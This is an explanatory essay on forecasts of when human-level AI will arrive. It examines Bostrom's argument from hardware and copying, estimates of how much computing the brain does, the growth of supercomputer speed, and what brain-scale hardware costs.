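# When Human-Level AI Will Arrive: Timeline Forecasts and the Argument from Hardware and Copying

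## What is being forecast, and the argument made in 2000

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a human can. Researchers have published guesses about its arrival since the 1950s. Such a forecast is called a *timeline*, and forecasters usually give it as the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. One influential way to argue about timelines is to estimate how much computing a human brain does, project the growth of computer speed until machines match it, and then ask what else a builder would need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument from hardware in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000). He added that once one such machine existed, further copies would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware to run them.

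### Different milestones under similar names

Forecasts of human-level AI differ in what they predict. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the usual current name for human-level AI that is not limited to one field, but there is no agreed test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. The charter of the AI company OpenAI requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A much stricter definition requires it to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores models on ten domains from a psychological theory of intelligence, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on it in 2025.

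Surveys of researchers have used the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) in two senses. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, used a far higher bar, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, give the AI Impacts sense in their summary but attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to an AI Impacts survey in a later chapter. From here on, HLMI means the AI Impacts milestone.

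The forecast date can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In the newest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the 50% year for HLMI was 2042. When the surveyors asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% year was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The two dates are 56 years apart, though the events seem nearly the same. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

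The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though they suspect that definitions and phrasing explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for a similar gap in the previous round, that full automation also requires economic deployment. This fits badly with the question as Portfolio reports it, which concerns what machines *could* automate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI dates have had far more coverage than the occupation dates. A headline saying that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s leaves out the later dates they gave for occupations.

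Two forecasters can also agree on what kind of machine they mean and still be predicting different events. A company may have a capability well before customers use it widely, and the effect on wages or productivity may come later still. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 might therefore both be right.

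*Superintelligence* lies beyond these human-level milestones. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He used "weak superintelligence" for a mind that has roughly human abilities but runs much faster.

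### Units, and three terms for today's models

The older arguments use *ops*, operations per second, or MIPS, millions of instructions per second, as units of computer speed. A good personal computer in 2000 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or 10⁹ ops. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second and the total work in a job in FLOP. An instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work, but writers tend to treat them as roughly interchangeable because the estimates in this subject differ by factors of a thousand.

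Bostrom's range for the human brain, 100 million to 100 billion MIPS, is the same as the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops in his 1998 paper. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics, he presents it as an estimate of the hardware needed to replicate human cognition, not as a measure of intelligence, which he says will also depend on the software.

For current AI models, *training* is the one-time computation that produces the model. A program makes many small adjustments to an enormous set of numbers, called the *weights*, to improve the model's outputs on example data. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them has the model, so copying the model means copying the weights. *Inference* is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model. A developer therefore pays for training once per model and for inference at every use.

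### The broken promises

Bostrom begins by conceding that the history of AI is "littered with broken promises" and that half a century of computing had produced nothing with general-purpose intelligence.

The most frequently quoted promise comes from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many accounts date this to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage (the work they do relatively best) in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, loosely structured problems or face-to-face service. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks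 the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay have held up remarkably well.

The mathematician I. J. Good is a clearer example because he gave specific years. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design its own successors would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser puts the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973, and finds that later writers often exaggerate how strong it was.

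Bostrom answers that the early projects failed because their hardware was too weak, and that this problem was going away. He writes that the computers of the 1960s and 1970s had less processing power than a cockroach, so no program running on them could have reached human level. If the brain estimate is anywhere near right, this explains why the early projects had to fail, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only thing missing. His 1998 paper comes closer to saying that it was, naming weak hardware as *the* cause of the stagnation in the seventies and eighties.

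Some people at the time instead saw the obstacle as what this argument calls software. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that a computer could imitate the brain only if somebody could describe the brain exactly, and nobody could. He thought suitable hardware would probably be available if researchers solved the theoretical problem within a few years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the methods of the day in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected to find his critique poor but concluded that it was largely correct.

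The hardware extrapolation was also not new in 2000. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three projected computer power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Bostrom's graph of computing growth also comes from Moravec.

### The argument, link by link

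Bostrom wrote the article in 1999, and the journal *Futures* printed it in 2003 with five commentaries. Its core is a short chain:

1. An effective artificial intelligence needs input and output devices, hardware and software.
2. The input and output devices already exist.
3. Hardware to match the brain does not exist yet, but if computer speed keeps doubling every two years or so, it almost certainly will well before 2050.
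4. The software is possible in principle, since human brains already do the job. Researchers might work out how the brain learns and build a machine that they then educate like a toddler, or they might scan one particular brain in fine detail and simulate it.
5. It is therefore reasonable to take seriously the possibility that everything required will be in place within fifty years.

The conclusion needs all three ingredients, so it can be no stronger than the weakest, which is the software. Bostrom admits that he can't say rigorously how long the software will take, and he offers what he calls plausibility arguments.

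He then describes four consequences. The first is easy copying: artificial minds could quickly become very numerous, which would amplify the original breakthrough.

Next, he argues that machines would soon surpass human level. If speed doubles every two years, machines starting at human speed would think 128 times as fast as people after fourteen years, or seven doublings. Greater speed alone would produce only what his 1998 paper calls "weak superintelligence." Qualitatively smarter machines would require better software, which he expects to improve alongside hardware.

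He also expects technology in general to speed up, because machines cleverer than humans would do research more effectively. Some of them might design still better machines, which would design better ones in turn. The returns from this process might diminish once researchers have found the easy improvements, and he sees "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

The last consequence is that such machines would be potential agents, not merely tools. They could take the initiative and make their own plans, and economists might class them as labour instead of capital.

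None of these consequences depends on the fifty-year forecast. Someone who thinks that date is far too early can still accept that a human-level program will be easy to copy whenever it arrives.

Bostrom sees no warrant for dismissing the possibility of greater-than-human machines within fifty years, and he thinks the consequences would be large enough to merit serious attention. He predicts no date. In his reply to critics he goes slightly further and asks that the fifty-year claim be given "substantial probability", without giving a number. The 1998 paper outlines a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had meant only that there was a case for it, and that he himself put the chance by 2033 below 50%.

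The argument is hard to refute because its claim is modest. If no such machine exists by 2050, Bostrom can still say that the possibility deserved attention in 2000. The individual steps are easier to prove wrong, especially the one about hardware, where he expected the best supercomputer to reach the top of his estimated range for the brain's computing power before 2019.

### Input and output

Bostrom calls the input and output step "trivial" because video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already exist. In his 1998 paper, he explains that the step matters because a machine that learns as a child does needs rich sensory input and some way to interact with its surroundings. He thought cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs could supply both.

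Ellen Jenkins, one of the commentators in *Futures*, called this his "by far most astounding claim". As Bostrom quotes her, she objected that he was equating signal processing with human experience, which comes with cultural and social frameworks and in which emotion shapes perception and thought. On her view, the pixels from a camera are far from what a child takes in when it looks at a face.

Bostrom says the idea that input and output will hold machines back "does not fit the evidence". He grants that human sensory life is far richer than anything the devices of the time could provide, but notes that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can develop normal cognitive faculties through very narrow channels, especially if the deficit began early in life. Computers already had high-resolution video and stereo sound, which carry much more than those channels, and senses that people lack,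 such as infrared vision. He adds that his argument leaves room for as much emotion as human thinking turns out to need, since a machine modelled on the brain would include it.

The reply works against an objection about bandwidth, but less well against what Jenkins seems to have meant. A blind or paralysed child still has a human brain and grows up among people who talk to and teach the child, so the example shows that a narrow channel is enough for that kind of learner. Whether it is enough for a machine depends on what the machine's software can make of the signal. Jenkins's worry therefore still stands, but it applies to a different step of the argument.

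Later experience also supports Bostrom on bandwidth. Large language models learned most of what they can do from text, without a body. They also learned from text much of the culture that Jenkins thought a camera would miss.

The difficulty of output, unlike that of input, depends on how human-level AI is defined. If it means intellectual work, a screen and a network connection are enough for most of it. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and nursing, so it requires robotic arms that not only exist but can work in a stranger's kitchen more cheaply than a person would. Simon had expected people to keep roughly this kind of work. Bostrom's word "trivial" is fair for the milestone he had in mind but understates the difficulty of HLMI, the milestone in the best-known surveys.

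The next three sections test the brain estimate, the extrapolation of computer speed and the software step. The four after that test the claim about copying, and the rest cover how people forecast arrival dates today and what the evidence supports.

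## How much computing a human brain does

Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, using a different method for each end of the range. He took the lower figure from Hans Moravec, who had worked out how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled that up to a whole brain. Bostrom got the upper figure by counting the signals that pass between nerve cells.

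### Counting synapses

Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, where it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Bostrom multiplied four round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × (5 × 10³) synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

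He counted each bit as one operation and wrote the answer as 10¹⁷ ops.

He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant: large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. He saw one reason for a higher figure. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and simulating this would require time steps of about a thousandth of a second, a tenth as long as he had assumed. He kept his figure because he suspected that the other numbers behind it were too high.

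An average firing rate of 100 spikes per second is probably too high. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the average between 0.1 and 1. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. Some neurons can briefly exceed 100 spikes per second, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that as an average. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

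At one signal per second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If each signal also counts as one operation instead of five, it falls to 5 × 10¹⁴, only five times Moravec's figure.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs already did something similar. His calculation has three steps:

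1. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole image refreshes about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and ten rounds per second take a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
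3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops.

The last step depends on how size is measured. Moravec compared the volumes of the retina and the brain. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹² ops. Bostrom describes the method as multiplying the computing power of a single neuron by the number of neurons in the brain, but that would give 10¹², not the 10¹⁴ he reports. Using volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate by a factor of 100, though volume may still be the better guide, since neurons with more connections take up more room and presumably do more work.

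Moravec checked his estimate against chess. He equated the speed at which Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves with 3 million MIPS on a general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. It is the ratio of the Deep Blue figure to the brain figure, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

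A better check would be to repeat the calculation for another part of the brain. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reports that a similar calculation for early auditory processing also gave 10¹⁴. This is some support for the estimate, but early auditory processing, like the retina, is a sensory system near the edge of the brain, so neither result is much evidence about the parts that plan or reason.

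Bostrom replies that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is probably at least as redundant as the retina. Edge detection is a low-level task, so he expects evolution to have optimised it more thoroughly than higher thought. Carlsmith is more cautious and gives retina-based estimates less weight than estimates based on signals. He is unsure how much computing a full replica of the retina would take, and some neural network models of its cells suggest more than Moravec allowed.

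### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

Bostrom's total works out to 2.5 million operations per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, and Moravec's to 1,000. Moravec concedes that 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without representing each neuron.

A pocket calculator, for comparison, can be reproduced in software in two ways. One is to simulate every transistor on its chip, which takes a lot of computing but requires only a wiring diagram and a rule for how transistors behave. The other is to write a short program that adds and multiplies. This takes far less computing, but the programmer has to know what the calculator is for.

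The upper figure therefore assumes that every signal matters separately, while the lower one assumes that most of the brain's detail can be left out and that someone knows how to do so. Correcting the firing rate brings the two closer, as the arithmetic above showed. But besides processing the signals a neuron receives, a simulation also has to compute when the neuron fires and how it changes as it learns. Including this computation brings the top of Carlsmith's range back to 10¹⁷.

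The lower figure depends on replacing groups of neurons with efficient substitutes. Bostrom writes that unless researchers can build these substitutes without first building a whole brain, the saving will only become available *after* someone has made a human-equivalent AI. In that case the first such machine, if it copied the brain, would need hardware nearer the top of the range. Bostrom's argument treats hardware and software separately, but here the amount of hardware required depends on how much researchers already know about the software.

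That knowledge may be hard to get. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied analogues of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of the chip, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

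### Later estimates

Most later estimates also count signals or parts of neurons, and differ mainly in how much detail they keep. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists his estimate with others.

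The Blue Brain project, which a Swiss institute and IBM launched in 2005, planned a much more detailed simulation. It aimed to model 10,000 neurons, including their shapes and membrane channels, in real time on a computer doing 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain in this detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. But a brain of 10¹¹ neurons is ten million times the size of that model, so scaling up in proportion gives about 2 × 10²⁰, ten times his figure.

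Sandberg and Bostrom then set out several such levels for whole brain emulation, the scanning and simulation of one particular brain, which Bostrom had listed as a route to the software. They estimated that a model representing only populations of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a network of individual spiking neurons 10¹⁸, a model of the electrical activity within each neuron 10²², and one that also tracks the cell's chemistry 10²⁵. Simulating every molecule would take 10⁴³. At a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, most participants seemed to think the necessary level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. That range covers a factor of ten million, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

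These figures are rough, and one doesn't match its inputs. The estimate for spiking neurons uses 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per connection at each time step, and 1,000 time steps per second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith noticed that the table lists 10¹⁸.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that an emulation must preserve all the relevant detail of a brain, while the designers of an AI can use any algorithm that works. An AI might therefore need much less computing than Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply.

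AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) instead starts from communication, measured by how many connections signals cross each second. Engineers also measure this for supercomputers, and in the few machines AI Impacts compared, it rose in proportion to FLOP per second. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. AI Impacts warns that this range leaves out uncertainty about the method itself. The method is open to doubt because brains and supercomputers may strike different balances between moving information and calculating with it.

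Carlsmith's report is the most careful of these. It starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows one FLOP for each signal, assuming that a signal mainly adds a small amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. With firing decisions and learning included, he finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

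| Estimate | Method | Operations or FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals through synapses, 5 bits each | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections, 200 calculations per second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 2005 postscript | Blue Brain's detailed neurons, scaled up | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulating a particular brain, from spiking neurons to cell chemistry | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
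| AI Impacts, 2017 | Communication between neurons, converted to FLOP | 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals at lower firing rates, plus firing decisions and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The table leaves out the extremes. An earlier survey by AI Impacts (2015) found published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸. The cluster between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out, most signal-counting estimates use the same approach with slightly different inputs. If that approach is wrong, all the estimates that use it are wrong.

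One uncertain part of Carlsmith's estimate is how much computing it takes to determine when a neuron fires. He thinks the largest source of that uncertainty is probably the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, though simple models treat them as passive wires. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If modeling each neuron in the brain required such a network, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about two million times his central figure.

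He doesn't put much weight on this result. It came from a single unpublished study, which itself said that a smaller network might work. Needing a big network to predict a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane wouldn't show that the hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can.

Carlsmith also gives a more general argument that simulating dendrites adds little computation, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Dendrites branch like a tree, which limits how many separate computations they can perform on their inputs. In Carlsmith's toy example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update without dendrites and 1,120 with ten active branches. But this assumes that the simulation already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's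 own estimate counts computation for an input only when a spike arrives, so if the branches had to be updated at every time step, they could multiply the total a hundredfold or more.

Nobody can yet settle this by experiment, because neuroscientists cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once. Carlsmith found that the experts' answers depended a good deal on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biological complexity and ask for evidence before leaving anything out.

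### Processing power and intelligence

Ellen Jenkins, who objected in *Futures* to Bostrom's treatment of cameras and robot arms, also objected to estimating the brain's processing power at all. Bostrom quotes her as charging that he and AI developers treat levels of intelligence as "expressions of processing power & speed of calculations". He replied that the estimate concerns hardware and does not measure intelligence.

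His answer correctly defends the argument's logic. But Jenkins had some reason for her suspicion, because Bostrom and Moravec do sometimes use processing power as a rough measure of intelligence. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom writes that the computers of the 1970s, which had roughly the computing power of insects, "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". Moravec goes further and credits a 100-MIPS robot with "mental power similar to a 100,000-neuron housefly".

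"Operations" may also mean different things in a brain and in a computer. The estimates above count different things: Bostrom counts bits arriving at synapses, Moravec counts the instructions in a vision program, and Carlsmith counts FLOP. Even converting between computer units can be unreliable. Sotala converts Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second to 10¹¹ FLOP per second, a thousandfold reduction, using a rough rule from Sandberg and Bostrom that FLOP grow as MIPS to the power of 0.8. But Sandberg and Bostrom also found that the constant in this rule varies between computers by a factor of at least a hundred, and Sotala says there is no reliable way to convert.

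Carlsmith avoids this problem by estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform the tasks a brain performs, rather than how many the brain is "equivalent" to. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. Similarly, someone who wants to build a brick bridge could study a nearby steel one and work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. A cleverer design might need far fewer bricks.

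A machine needs enough memory as well as speed, although Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck in brain simulation. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, so a computer that reaches his figure for operations per second might still fall short in practice.

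All these estimates assume that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything the brain does. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum effects inside neurons play a part in thought. This would undermine the estimates, but Bostrom considers the proposal implausible and Carlsmith leaves it aside.

If the assumptions hold, the number is a rough estimate of how much hardware would be enough for someone who already had the software. It doesn't measure how hard the software is to find or how much computing training would take. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his figures in a forecast that tries to account for training.

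The roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates the gap between having enough computing power to simulate a brain and knowing how to do it. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to *attempting* an emulation of an invertebrate. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main reason.

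## The extrapolation of computer speed and what was built

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed about 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The low estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, was about 67 times that, and the high estimate, 10¹⁷, was about 67,000 times. Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate when supercomputers would reach each figure.

### One law, several doubling times

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would instead double every two years. Bostrom points out that someone who cites Moore's law may therefore mean a doubling time of one year, two years or whatever the latest data show. He adds that Moore was describing density, while a forecaster of AI cares about speed. Density and speed had risen together until Bostrom wrote, but he thought they might diverge, so he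 restated the law as growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

Computer speed has to double about six times to go from 1.5 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and about sixteen times to reach 10¹⁷. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom's 1998 paper predicts 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Exact arithmetic gives roughly 2004 to 2007 and 2014 to 2022, so some of his dates are a year or two late, and he doesn't explain the difference.

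Bostrom's 2000 article reaches the high estimate differently. IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10¹⁵ ops around 2005. Starting from that figure and assuming a "conservative" doubling time of two years, Bostrom found that the best supercomputer would reach 10¹⁷ ops before 2019. The doubling time was conservative, but starting from Blue Gene assumed much faster growth until 2005. The fastest machine in 2000 ran at about 10¹³ ops, so finishing Blue Gene on schedule required a hundredfold gain in five years, or a doubling every nine months. Two-year doublings from that machine would not have reached 10¹⁷ ops until around 2026.

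### The record-holding machines

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Its lists and Bostrom's postscripts are enough to score the forecasts.

| Speed (operations per second) | Forecast | Machine | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 (1998 paper) | Blue Gene/L | By October 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Around 2005 (IBM's plan, used in the 2000 article) | Roadrunner | May 2008 |
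| 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 (1998 paper); before 2019 (2000 article) | Summit | By June 2018 |

Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in October 2005, which was above the low estimate for the brain but only about a quarter of the speed IBM had planned. The first machine past 10¹⁵ was Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which TOP500 (2008) lists at 1.026 × 10¹⁵. Ten years later, TOP500 (2018) listed Summit, at Oak Ridge, at 1.22 × 10¹⁷. If theoretical peak speed is used instead of measured speed, the last milestone, 10¹⁷, was passed by 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight came online with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ and a measured speed of 9.3 × 10¹⁶.

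The 2000 forecast came true because two errors cancelled. The 10¹⁵ machine arrived three years later than predicted, but from Roadrunner to Summit the record doubled every 17 months, faster than the predicted two years. The 1998 forecast was more accurate about the rate of growth. Between December 1997 and June 2018 the record doubled every 15 months on average, halfway between the two doubling times Bostrom assumed.

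Growth has slowed since. The current record holder, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in June 2026, a doubling every 23 months since Summit. Much of that growth came from building bigger machines. LineShine draws 42 megawatts and Summit drew 9, so speed per watt rose less than fourfold in eight years, compared with about 32-fold in the ten years between Roadrunner and Summit.

### What the benchmark measures

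These speeds come from Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves an enormous system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A brain does nothing like this, and the same machine can look very different on another test. TOP500 (2026) gives three results for LineShine:

- 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on a version of Linpack that allows less precise numbers;
- 2.2 × 10¹⁸ on ordinary Linpack;
- 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on how fast the machine can move data.

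The highest figure is 360 times the lowest. LineShine also holds the HPCG record, so by that measure no machine on the list has reached Bostrom's high estimate.

The fairest benchmark depends on the software. A simulation that passes irregular signals between billions of neurons would probably behave more like HPCG. Today's AI models spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of low-precision numbers, which is closer to the fastest of the three tests. Bostrom's estimate allowed five bits per signal, so it doesn't require 64-bit numbers either. Using a different benchmark could easily move the milestone dates by several years in either direction.

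### Beyond fifteen years

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom writes that Moore's law "probably hasn't got much predictive power" beyond about fifteen years, which means after 2012. His entire range for the high estimate, 2015 to 2024, falls after that date. A forecaster looking that far ahead would have to ask what is physically feasible, and the answer can show what people could build but not when they will build it.

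Moravec was more confident. He recalled that engineers had published detailed warnings in the mid-1970s that chip progress was about to end, but it had sped up instead. So he gave little weight to a new round of warnings in 1996. Chips did keep improving, but he had also expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over within about a decade, and they didn't.

Specialised chips did more to keep the growth going. Each of Summit's 4,356 nodes had six graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Lilly reported in *Nvidia helps US regain supercomputing crown for the first time since 2012* that Ian Buck, an executive at the GPU maker Nvidia, said at the time that GPUs were the way forward now that Moore's law had ended. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. LineShine, which now holds the record, uses no GPUs, but most machines on the latest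 list use GPUs or similar accelerators.

Spending has mattered even more for AI. Machine-learning chips have become 36% faster each year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). If both rates hold for the same period, the number of chips sold must be growing by more than 80% a year, so most of the growth in computing power comes from buying more chips.

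As a result, the TOP500 list has become a poor guide to AI developers' computing power. The November 2026 edition had the same top ten as the June one and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that most new hardware now goes to AI data centres and never appears on the list. Funding limits this kind of growth, and Bostrom warned in 1998 that progress could slow if funding levelled out, "as it sooner or later will".

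### What brain-scale hardware costs

A record-breaking supercomputer shows what is technically possible, but hardly any AI researchers could use one in 2005. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for comparable machines to reach them. Moravec thought record-breaking supercomputers were irrelevant, because he saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000, and expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ ops before 2030.

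Moravec had changed his forecast several times before settling on that date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² ops and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s he saw that nobody would fund such a project, and he allowed twenty years for a smaller effort. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10¹³ ops and predicted that a $10,000 computer would meet it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10¹⁴ and lowered the price to $1,000. The new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030 because computing had been getting cheaper at an increasing rate.

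In 2009 Moravec wrote that the fall in costs had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace (2015), who quotes this revision in a post for AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for the slowdown. She also thought his $1,000 threshold was far too low. She estimated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million, and that people would build human-level AI by the time it cost that much. Raising the threshold a thousandfold brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

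Grace then calculated the hourly cost of hardware to match each brain estimate. In 2015, a dollar an hour paid for about 10¹³ FLOP per second. She converted Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which would cost $3 an hour. Sotala used a different version of the same rule and got a far lower figure, 10¹¹. If Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, Grace wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

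Epoch AI reports that Google's TPU v6e is currently the best value among AI chips, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. This is about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second per dollar, counting a 16-bit operation as sixteen bit-operations. The last column below spreads the purchase price over three years of continuous use. The 2015 prices for Carlsmith's and Bostrom's estimates come from applying Grace's rate to them.

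| Brain estimate | FLOP per second | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, best current AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | half a cent |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | $100 | 17 cents |
| Kurzweil, as Grace cites him | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $1.70 |
| Bostrom's high estimate | 10¹⁷ | $10,000 | $17 |
| Emulation, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $170 |
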